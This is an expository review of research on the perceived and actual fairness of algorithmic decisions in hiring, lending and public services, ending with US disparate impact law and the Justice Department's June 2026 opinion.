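Results from hiring may not apply to welfare or the courts. In the consumer analysis, the preference for humans was 0.12 standard deviations in business operations and management, 0.40 in social welfare and 0.45 in law and public safety. The last two figures come from only 15 and 28 results. Most of the human resources studies were done in the United States and Germany, so we know little about other countries.

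Attitudes also seem to be changing. Among consumers, the preference for humans fell from 0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019 to 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later studies, people no longer judged AI to be less competent than humans, but they still felt somewhat more negative about it. Some of the fall could be because researchers chose different tasks. Familiarity alone may not explain it, because *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that aversion was stronger in countries where more people used the internet. The newest studies in the consumer analysis date from 2023, so we can learn little from them about people who have since got used to asking a chatbot for advice.

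## Explanation, appeal and human involvement: what changes perceived fairness

A lender can change how fair a refusal seems without changing its model. It can give reasons, allow an appeal, let applicants ask for a person from the start, put a loan officer in charge of the decision, or pay an outside auditor to check for bias. The study of US job seekers by Wang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, compares all five.

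In a conjoint experiment, 1,919 job seekers each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems varied at random in six features: who decides, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it includes an explanation, a human evaluation on request from the start (an opt-out), a human review after a rejection (an appeal) and an independent bias audit. Because the features varied independently, the effect of each one is the difference between how often participants chose systems with it and without it. For example, they chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without one.

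| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides on AI suggestions, instead of the AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| The AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of the AI alone | +25.7 |
| Appeal | +15.6 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 |
| Explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

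The participants also rated how acceptable each system was, and the ranking was similar. But the employers were imaginary, and participants gave up nothing to get any feature, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. People may also choose a system because they expect to do well under it, without thinking it fairer, so experiments that measure perceived fairness directly are a useful check.

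### Giving reasons

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested the effect of giving different kinds of reasons for a decision on 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who applied for a master's course. They then read the authority's decision, which either carried an official's signature or stated that it was fully automated. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a decision that gave no reason.

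| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the "applicable regulations" were followed | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria, and what caused the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When no reasons were given, people rated automated decisions 0.58 points lower than human ones. Individual reasons narrowed the gap to about 0.2 points, and in the university case it almost disappeared. The estimates also imply that people would rate an automated decision explained by a specific cause about 0.6 points higher than a human decision given without a reason. An authority whose staff send refusals without reasons might therefore seem fairer if it automated them and explained them properly.

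The statement about regulations raised fairness ratings even though it gave the applicant no information. In the university case, people thought a human decision with this statement was as fair as one with individual reasons. So a higher rating doesn't show that an explanation has informed anyone.

Overall, it made no significant difference whether the authority gave the cause of the result or a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed it. In the daycare case, however, people preferred the cause. The mother learned either that her chosen centres were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away. Perhaps the counterfactual sounded like blame, even though it was more useful for finding a place.

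An applicant who accepts a decision needs different reasons from one who disputes it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, where a person regards the decision as correct but wants a different one, from contesting a decision she thinks is wrong. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income, she knows what to aim for. To check whether the lender recorded her income correctly, she also needs the figure it used.

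More information can also draw attention to faults. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 people read about a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan. Participants rated the bank's information as fairer when it explained how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the result. But in earlier research cited in the paper, fuller explanations also led people to question how the lender used such facts. Explaining a decision may therefore make a lender seem less fair if its reasons are poor.

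### Appeal

Some versions of the loan scenario let Kim appeal, either by sending objections and new information to the same system or by asking a different person to make a new decision using the existing information. Participants rated the bank's procedure more highly when Kim could appeal, but they still tended to think that Kim had little say in the process or influence over the result. Yurrita and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which no appeal design made the process seem fairer, so the benefit may depend on the details.

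People might value an appeal because it corrects mistakes or shows that the institution takes them seriously, as Lind and Tyler theorize. The conjoint experiment can help separate these explanations because it varied the error rate. If a system wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified applicants, an appeal can help at most 10 of them, compared with 30 at an error rate of 30%. Someone who values appeals only for correcting mistakes should therefore value them more at the higher error rate. At an error rate of 10%, an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15 points. If its value grew in proportion to the errors, the effect would be 45 points at an error rate of 30%.

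The effect barely changed. An ordinary significance test could not establish this, because a small or noisy study would also fail to find a change. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they decided to treat a change of up to 5 points in either direction as negligible. They then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval lay inside that range.

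| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% (points) | 90% confidence interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

Human involvement failed the test, but it did not support the error-correction theory either, because its value fell as errors became more common. That fall is uncertain, since it was not significant in a different statistical model.

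The simplest version of the error-correction theory therefore looks wrong, but this doesn't prove that applicants value an appeal for the respect it shows. They may have doubted that an employer with a careless system would run a careful appeal, so an appeal would have seemed no more useful even when errors were more common. They may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested. Or they may have counted each feature as a separate advantage without considering how the features interact.

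Self-interest could also explain the result. An appeal gives everyone who is rejected a second chance, including those the employer rejected correctly, so the desire for one need not grow with the error rate. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence than algorithms. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for a human reviewer. This explanation is close to Thibaut and Walker's self-interest theory.

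Whichever of these explanations is right, an employer that cuts wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% can't expect applicants to care less about being able to appeal. They might care less at an error rate of 1%, which the experiment didn't include.

### A person from the start

An opt-out was worth about 13 points to the job seekers, but people who want the option may not use it. In an experiment described in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 real applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five of those given a choice picked the AI, possibly because they could book its interviews sooner.

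This is consistent with the preference for human involvement in the conjoint experiment, because human recruiters made every hiring decision in the field experiment and applicants chose only who would ask the questions. Many may also have been glad to have the option of a person, even though they didn't take it. Their choices still show that a faster process can outweigh any discomfort people feel about talking to a machine.

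Opting out can have drawbacks that surveys omit. The human route may be slower, and an employer may draw conclusions about the people who ask for it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up analysis of the same experiment that examines the choice of interviewer as a possible signal. If recruiters came to believe that weaker candidates avoid the AI, asking for a person could hurt an applicant's chances. An employer could prevent this by hiding each applicant's choice from the people who make the decision.

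### A person who decides, or one who supervises

The experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach on policing, school admissions and refugee placement also varied how much work the human did. Each of the 1,598 US participants read about one of four procedures in all three settings and rated its fairness from 1 to 7, without knowing the outcome of any case.

| Procedure | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
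|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides without an algorithm | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A human always analyses the case and also sees the algorithm's assessment | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human can decide but usually relies on the algorithm | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| The algorithm decides | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Participants thought that combining an algorithm with a thorough human analysis was the fairest option, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. Expected accuracy doesn't explain why they considered the algorithm alone the least fair, since they expected it to be about as accurate as the human alone.

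Adding a human who usually relied on the algorithm raised the average rating by only 0.20 points, or roughly 0.13 standard deviations, based on the researchers' figure of about 1.55 points for one standard deviation. Some other experiments may have found no benefit from a human supervisor because the effect is so small. In the loan study, a bank employee checked the algorithm's decision only when the algorithm had low confidence in it, and Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that this made the procedure seem fairer. They had planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, equivalent to about half a standard deviation between two groups, so they would usually have missed an effect of 0.13.

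Supervision may also have drawbacks that offset its benefits. In exploratory analyses of the loan study, participants thought the process was less consistent and more open to bias when an employee supervised it. Consistency and freedom from bias are both on Leventhal's list of criteria. If an employee looks at only some applications, an applicant may wonder whether everyone got the same treatment.

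People respond much more favourably when a person clearly makes the decision. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI decided whether a property was illegal, and a warning letter followed. In the other, a civil servant reviewed the AI's assessment and decided whether to send the warning. Participants rated the version with the civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. They also saw it as more competent, more honest and better-intentioned, though its average rating for good intentions was still slightly negative.

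Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their two studies differ because the civil servant used the AI as an adviser, while the bank employee only watched for its mistakes. They cite another experiment in which a human supervised every algorithmic decision, again without a detectable effect on fairness ratings. This makes it less likely that the bank employee failed to improve perceived fairness only because they saw so few cases. But the bank study was also about a private loan, while the rental study was about law enforcement. Participants in the rental study also answered questions about the decision-maker's ability and character before they rated fairness, which may have drawn their attention to the civil servant. A firmer test would compare a supervisor with a decision-maker in the same scenario.

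How researchers ask the question also matters. Participants in the conjoint experiment saw two systems side by side, which makes a difference between them more noticeable, while those in the loan study saw only one. The conjoint experiment also described the human as the person who decides, and this seems to have mattered more than how many applicants that person would see. If an AI screens applicants first, a human may never look at the ones it rejects. Yet job seekers liked this arrangement only 3 points less than one in which the AI makes suggestions and a human decides every case, and the difference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common.

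### An independent audit

The bias audit had the smallest effect in the conjoint experiment, less than half that of an appeal. Wang and colleagues had expected this, because an audit is designed to detect patterns across groups and gives a rejected applicant no way to reopen her case. Participants also knew only that an audit was available, not who would carry it out or what it would find. A published result might have had a larger effect.

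Audits are important despite their low ratings. If a system rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, an applicant can't learn this from her own letter or from an appeal. Audits can reveal such patterns, but it is hard for any one applicant to notice this protection.

An audit could also give individuals specific grounds to challenge a decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes software that tests each decision for the influence of information related to protected characteristics. A rejected candidate could then learn, for instance, by how many points such information had lowered her score and that she would otherwise have advanced. It is less clear whether applicants would trust such a report or employers would willingly share it.

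### Designing a process that people can use

Specific reasons, an appeal and an opt-out help an applicant act on her own behalf. A human decision-maker and a general audit may also help her, but she has to rely on other people to make them work. An employer that replaces appeals with an audit therefore takes away one way for applicants to act for themselves, even if the audit makes the system less biased.

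A lender can start with the letter, which can state the rule, the facts the lender used, the reason for the refusal and what would have changed the result. Seeing the facts lets an applicant spot mistakes, such as the paid debt listed as unpaid in the earlier example. If a loan officer made the decision with advice from a model, the letter should also explain the officer's reasoning. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that human involvement makes a decision harder to contest in this respect, because the applicant needs to understand how the person used the model's recommendation.

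The same paper separates the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. To start a review, it requires only signs of a serious possibility of error. An applicant with a receipt for the debt would meet that standard without having to prove that the lender would otherwise have approved her. Requiring such proof at the outset would defeat most appeals, since applicants rarely know how the model works.

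*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that an appeal needs an impartial reviewer, a deadline, access to the full record and a way to correct mistakes. It warns that without these, people learn from appeals that "process" is only for show. A company can have a separate unit handle appeals and let people take unresolved complaints to an outside body. The experiments suggest giving a person real responsibility for the original decision and telling applicants so, which is honest only if that person has the time and authority to disagree with the model.

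Institutions also need to check how these procedures work in practice. At the micro-lender Kiva, Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues ran workshops in which nine employees helped develop measures of fair process and treatment, to use alongside measures of outcomes. The number of applications an employer receives isn't a reliable guide to whether job seekers accept its procedures, because those in the conjoint experiment were more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 out of 5 on average) than to agree that such employers have the right to decide this way (2.85). An employer would learn more from how many rejected applicants appeal, how long they wait and how many succeed, though these figures don't capture mistakes about people who never appeal.

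## When actual and perceived fairness diverge

Giving applicants good reasons for decisions and a right of appeal can make a hiring system seem fairer even if it still rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. An employer can also close that gap without any applicant noticing. People disagree about what fairness requires, so the easiest way to see such a mismatch is to test the system against a stated measure, such as equal false negative rates, and compare the result with how fair people think the system is.

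### Systems that meet a measure but seem unfair

The lender in the loan example satisfies predictive parity but approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so it will look unfair to anyone who expects equal approval rates. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tested which fairness measure best matches lay people's judgements. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and true outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. Software chose each next question, up to a limit of 20 per person, to narrow down which of four measures the participant seemed to be following.

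| Measure that best matched the participant's answers | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had expected most people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Demographic parity is also the easiest measure to check, because participants can ignore the true outcomes and just count the predictions. In a smaller test that showed all the measures already calculated, the choices of 17 of 20 participants still matched demographic parity for crime, but only 9 of 20 did for cancer. One participant wondered afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

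In a separate survey, people chose between algorithms that traded accuracy against equality. The most accurate one was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, and the most equal one was right for about 86% of each. More people chose accuracy when the predictions could affect jail time or cancer treatment than when they concerned bail or flu. The most equal algorithm was less accurate for women as well as men, so anyone who chose it accepted levelling down.

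Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked whether people still want equality when they can see that prediction works better for one group. In their survey, a hospital uses AI to detect cancer in patients of Race A and Race B. In one question, participants read that a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. They then rated the fairness of three possible final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

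When the separate models were equally accurate, or the question did not mention their accuracy, participants gave their highest ratings to systems with equal accuracy for both races. When the separate models differed by 10 points, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating. It was rated significantly higher than a system that gave both races the average accuracy, but only marginally higher than one that gave both races the higher accuracy, 88%. Even this marginal lead is odd, because 88% for both is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged each system by how it departed from the separate models. Some participants may also have doubted that any system could reach 88% for Race B.

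The amount of training data also affected the ratings. When Race A had both more data and higher accuracy, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When Race A had lower accuracy despite having more data, participants more clearly preferred to keep the gap, presumably because a shortage of data could not explain it. This resembles the infra-marginality argument that error rates can differ between groups without any double standard.

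Tong and colleagues' sample was narrow. They surveyed people in the winter of 2023–24, recruiting through a computer science department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science, and kept only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey. They showed participants accuracy instead of base rates because they thought people would misread base rates. They also used the names Race A and Race B to avoid associations with real groups, but people may be less willing to accept a gap between Black and white patients if they know some of the history behind it.

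The two studies don't contradict each other, because Tong and colleagues never offered demographic parity as a choice. But lay preferences seem to depend heavily on what researchers show people, so a lender can't expect any one measure to make it look fair to everyone.

Most applicants never see such figures and can judge only from their own results and those of people they know. Suppose a refused applicant knows ten creditworthy applicants from her own group and ten from another. If the lender refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, the two sets of ten will still differ by two or more refusals about 39% of the time. If it refuses 40% in her group and 20% in the other, the ten from her group will have no more refusals than the other ten about 22% of the time. Her experience is therefore weak evidence about the lender's error rates, even if we generously assume that she knows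 who would have repaid.

She can learn just as little about her own case from the error rates, because she may be one of the creditworthy applicants the lender refused. Narayanan (2026) argues more broadly, in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, that the statistical properties of algorithms tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. That seems too strong for the error rates themselves, because a lender that halves its false negative rate approves reliable borrowers it would otherwise have refused. The claim is more convincing for gaps in error rates between groups, because a lender can close them without helping anyone.

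### Systems that treat people unfairly but seem fair

People judge a decision partly by whether they like the result, so they may approve of a system that is unfair to others. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), participants trusted a model more if they expected it to grant them a loan, regardless of how fair it actually was.

The result also seems to affect how fair people think real decisions are. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, ran an experiment in 39 courses at a German university, where 329 students received topics for presentations or projects. Lecturers told some courses that an AI would allocate the topics and others that the lecturer would, but the same algorithm made every allocation. In some courses, lecturers also said that the process was fair. Neither statement affected how fair students thought the process was, but students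 who were happier with their topic thought the process was much fairer. Some of this link could run the other way, since students who trusted the process may have felt better about their topic. A course topic also matters much less than a job or a loan.

If a model wrongly favours a majority, most of the people it assesses may still think it is fair. Suppose 80% of a lender's 900 majority applicants think its model is fair, but only 30% of its 100 minority applicants do. The lender can truthfully report that 75% of its applicants think the model is fair.

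People may also react less strongly to discrimination by a machine than by a person. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told 770 people about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of screening rated them lower. Some participants read that an algorithm did the screening, and others that a human resources specialist did. Average outrage was 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. Participants also saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings, and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

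The effect was smaller in a broadly representative British sample of 1,503 people, at 0.26 standard deviations compared with 0.42 in the main experiment. It doesn't seem to come from ignorance about technology, because among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, the effect was larger for those who said they knew more about AI. In another experiment, participants were more outraged if the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices, which supports the explanation based on prejudice.

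People can be less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible and still consider it unfair. In one experiment, participants rated the fairness of a company's hiring at an average of 18 out of 100 when an algorithm had screened women out and 20 when a person had, which is not a significant difference. Their outrage at the company after learning of the discrimination did not differ significantly either. Participants had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, and news of the discrimination raised their outrage less than it did when a person was responsible.

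A woman who is denied a job through discrimination loses it whether the decision came from a person who dislikes women or a program that copied old records. It may be reasonable to be angrier at the person, but anger often leads people to demand a remedy. Participants were also less likely to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

Other researchers have had conflicting results. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports four studies in which 1,252 people saw more sexism behind an algorithm's discrimination than behind the same act by a human. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who did not hold public bodies to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated. The childcare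 benefits scandal may have influenced this result too. Participants did assign less responsibility to a public body if an outside developer had built the algorithm, so a public body might escape some blame by buying an algorithm.

Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026), in *When AI is sexist*, studied 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States. Participants who read about discrimination by AI thought it was less threatening to women than participants who read about discrimination by people did, but they were no less willing to donate, protest or sign a petition. This is only slightly reassuring, because neither article made readers more willing to act than an article on an unrelated topic did.

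Reactions may also depend on who the victims are and how the algorithm seems to work. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, found that members of protected groups reacted more negatively to a discriminatory algorithm if it seemed to sort people into social categories as a human would. People often seem to attribute less malice to algorithms than to humans, but they don't reliably excuse the institutions that use them.

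Explanations can cause a more serious mistake by persuading people that an unfair model is fair. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 83 people made eight decisions using predictions from such a model, and some got more information about it than others. The average trust score was 16.8 among those with the least information and 25.3 among those with the most. The share who called the model fair was highest in the two groups with the most explanatory information. In 15 comments, participants worried that the model could not understand candidates as whole people, but that complaint would apply equally to a fair model.

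Explanations can also mislead. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude that explanations added to a finished model cannot certify that it is fair and can make a biased model look fair. They also cite evidence that explanations are systematically less accurate or useful for minorities, who may then find it harder to spot mistakes in their own cases.

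Giving people more information about a model does not ensure that they understand it better. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, people who better understood charts about a biased model noticed more of its bias, and those who noticed more bias trusted it less. These are correlations, but they suggest that an explanation protects people only if it helps them find what is wrong with the model.

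### Three aims and how to tell them apart

A lender can try to raise perceived fairness, raise actual fairness, or make people's judgements depend on how fair its decisions actually are. Suppose it tests three letters on applicants, some assessed by a fair model and others by a biased one. The table gives invented fairness ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Letter | Fair model | Biased model | Difference |
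|---|---|---|---|
| Current letter | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Reassuring letter | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Letter with relevant evidence | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The reassuring letter raises fairness ratings by one point whether or not the model is fair. The lender has to replace the biased model to make its decisions fairer, but doing so would raise its rating by only 0.2 points if it kept the current letter. With the letter that gives relevant evidence, ratings depend on whether the model is actually fair. A lender with a biased model has little reason to send that letter, which is a problem for anyone relying on lenders to inform applicants voluntarily.

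Reassurance is useful if people distrust a fair system because of a false belief. If their distrust is justified, reassurance harms them, because an applicant who thinks a wrongful refusal was fair is less likely to appeal.

Telling these effects apart requires an experiment with both a fair and an unfair system. Most of the experiments on explanations, appeals and human involvement did not vary how fair the underlying system was, so they could show that perceived fairness rose but not whether the rise was justified. The "Trust Junk" experiment used only an unfair model, so it doesn't show whether the same information would have raised trust in a fair model more. Explanations may also improve the decisions themselves, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports for parole decisions.

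The framework that Lindermayr and colleagues propose would require that experts can verify a system's formal fairness at every stage and that the people subject to its decisions judge it fair. The researchers want people's judgements to be "informed and well-calibrated". They expect people to weigh information carefully in some cases and rely on superficial cues in others, depending on factors such as time pressure, motivation and knowledge of AI. They plan workshops and interviews, then surveys and experiments, but the framework is at an early theoretical stage and remains untested.

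A system could pass both tests even if people judge it fair for bad reasons. For example, it could satisfy the formal checks and get high ratings because applicants received a pleasant letter. A fair system could also fail because applicants rate it poorly based on false beliefs about it. Better information would reduce both problems, but the framework does not yet specify how much people need to know, or what an institution should do if well-informed people still disagree.

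### Should public opinion define fairness?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate measure of fairness is the one that best matches what people consider fair in a given setting. But majorities can be wrong, as they were when they approved of shutting women and minorities out of jobs. Srivastava and colleagues call their own work descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, which they distinguish from normative ethics, the study of what people should do. Even if most people favour demographic parity, a court still has to ask whether it should adopt that measure. Public opinion is also hard to establish if it changes with the information people see.

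Defenders of a public role can reply by appealing to democratic legitimacy. Somebody has to choose between the conflicting measures, and if engineers or officials choose alone, they impose their own moral views on the people affected by the decisions. Srivastava and colleagues want those people to take part in the choice. Tong and colleagues add the practical argument that a correction may undermine trust if people think it overrides justified differences.

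This is a good argument for giving people a say, but a weaker one for treating their answer as correct. A city council can have the right to choose a measure and still choose a bad one, just as a parliament can pass an unjust law by a fair vote. Protection against discrimination matters partly because it limits what a majority can choose.

A survey doesn't give people much of a say. Online workers who judge imaginary defendants have nothing at stake and may have little in common with the people the algorithm will assess. Amsterdam's Participation Council had more of a say, because it examined a real proposal and got some inputs removed, but it could not stop the pilot. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, it had some process control but no decision control.

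## What the law requires and what audits can show

Discrimination law protects people even when most of the public is content with a system. It does not simply adopt one of the fairness measures described earlier. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a recruiter rejects women because they are women. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one protected group more than another without a good enough reason, whatever the intent. For example, an employer using the earlier model that rejects everyone with a long career break could face a disparate impact claim even if the employer never considered sex.

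The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither had much to do with performing the job well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. As Black and colleagues explain, a case has three steps:

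- The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
- The employer can defend the practice by showing that it relates to the job and is consistent with business necessity.
- The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

Courts and regulators have used similar steps for housing and credit.

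### The four-fifths rule

Employers often start with the four-fifths rule to judge whether a disparity is large enough to matter. This rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule concerns hiring, but the same arithmetic works for the lender in the earlier example, which approves 30% of group B and 50% of group A. Group B's rate is 60% of group A's, so the lender fails the test even though it satisfies predictive parity, with 80% of approved applicants repaying in each group.

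The lender can't pass by approving more people in B and still keep predictive parity. It would have to approve 400 people in B, and parity would require 80% of them, or 320, to repay, but only 300 people in B would repay a loan. It could instead approve only 375 people in A, but it would then refuse another 100 people who would have repaid.

Failing the test does not make a practice illegal, because the ratio matters only for the first step. The lender could reply that its score predicts default, which is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. An applicant could then point to the alternative model in the methods section, which approves 450 people in A and 350 in B. Either model approves 800 people, of whom 640 repay, so the lender's profit should be about the same. The alternative's ratio of 350/450, or 0.78, is still below four-fifths, but the lender would have trouble explaining why it refuses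 to switch.

The ratio can mislead in both directions. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is again 0.60, but chance could easily explain the difference. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.97, although members of the second group are four times as likely to be refused.

### Who has to look for an alternative?

Applicants usually have to prove that an alternative with a smaller disparity exists, but they rarely see the model or its data. Black and colleagues think the burden should fall on the firm. They argue that developers compare many versions of a model anyway, so a court should ask what reasonable steps the firm took to find one with a smaller disparity. Under their proposal, firms in employment, housing and credit would have to look for such a version before they deploy a model with unequal effects, and use it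 if they find one.

Their legal argument concerns the second step. If a firm could find an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, it makes little sense to call the current one necessary. Some older law supports this. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. The 1978 guidelines also called for employers to search for alternatives when studying whether a test was valid. But in 1975 the Supreme Court left it to the applicant to show that an alternative existed, and Congress adopted that arrangement in 1991. An applicant therefore can't count on a court to require employers to search for alternatives.

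The practical argument is stronger, because a firm can search far more easily than an applicant can. But a duty to search might not improve much, since some of the searches described earlier reduced disparities by only a point or two.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. This conclusion challenges the usual understanding of disparate impact.

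The Office argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear liability for disparities will make decisions by race to avoid them. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of an objective promotion exam after white firefighters did better. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination. The Office reasons that the government may not pressure employers into doing what the Constitution forbids the government to do. It therefore reads Title VII as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and this reading makes every step harder for applicants.

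| Step | Usual approach | Office of Legal Counsel's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes it | The same, with strict proof that nothing else explains the disparity |
| Business necessity | The employer shows a real connection to the job, often with a validation study | The practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful, and common tests and background checks presumably qualify |
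| Alternative | Some authorities accept one that costs slightly more or works slightly less well | It must work equally well at no greater cost, and reasonable doubt about either favours the employer |

*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with this account, because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That history may explain why the justices were suspicious, but the reason they gave was that Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives.

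The opinion also makes it harder for an employer to know whether it may search for a fairer model. If the employer refuses an equally effective model with a smaller racial gap, the Office would treat the refusal as a sign of discrimination. But the Office says that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance. Black and colleagues want firms to compare models by their racial gaps. An employer that finds such a model this way could reasonably be unsure whether the law requires or forbids adopting it.

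The Justice Department said the opinion would let businesses hire on performance. Former agency leaders called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), an economist points out that an employer who stops collecting data on disparities will lack evidence if sued.

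Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes the opinion as binding only the EEOC, while lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government say it isn't legally binding. The Office addressed the opinion to the EEOC's chair and did not state which agencies it binds. Federal agencies follow the Office's opinions by custom, but courts do not have to, and the Office cannot repeal a statute. Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII and state law. The Office also did not address age discrimination law, and it accepted that statistics can help prove intent.

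### Federal and state law in late 2026

The larger immediate change is in enforcement. Bloomberg Government reports that a 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop pursuing disparate impact. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the 1978 guidelines, and withdrawing them would remove the official basis for the four-fifths rule, though employers could still use it as a rough check.

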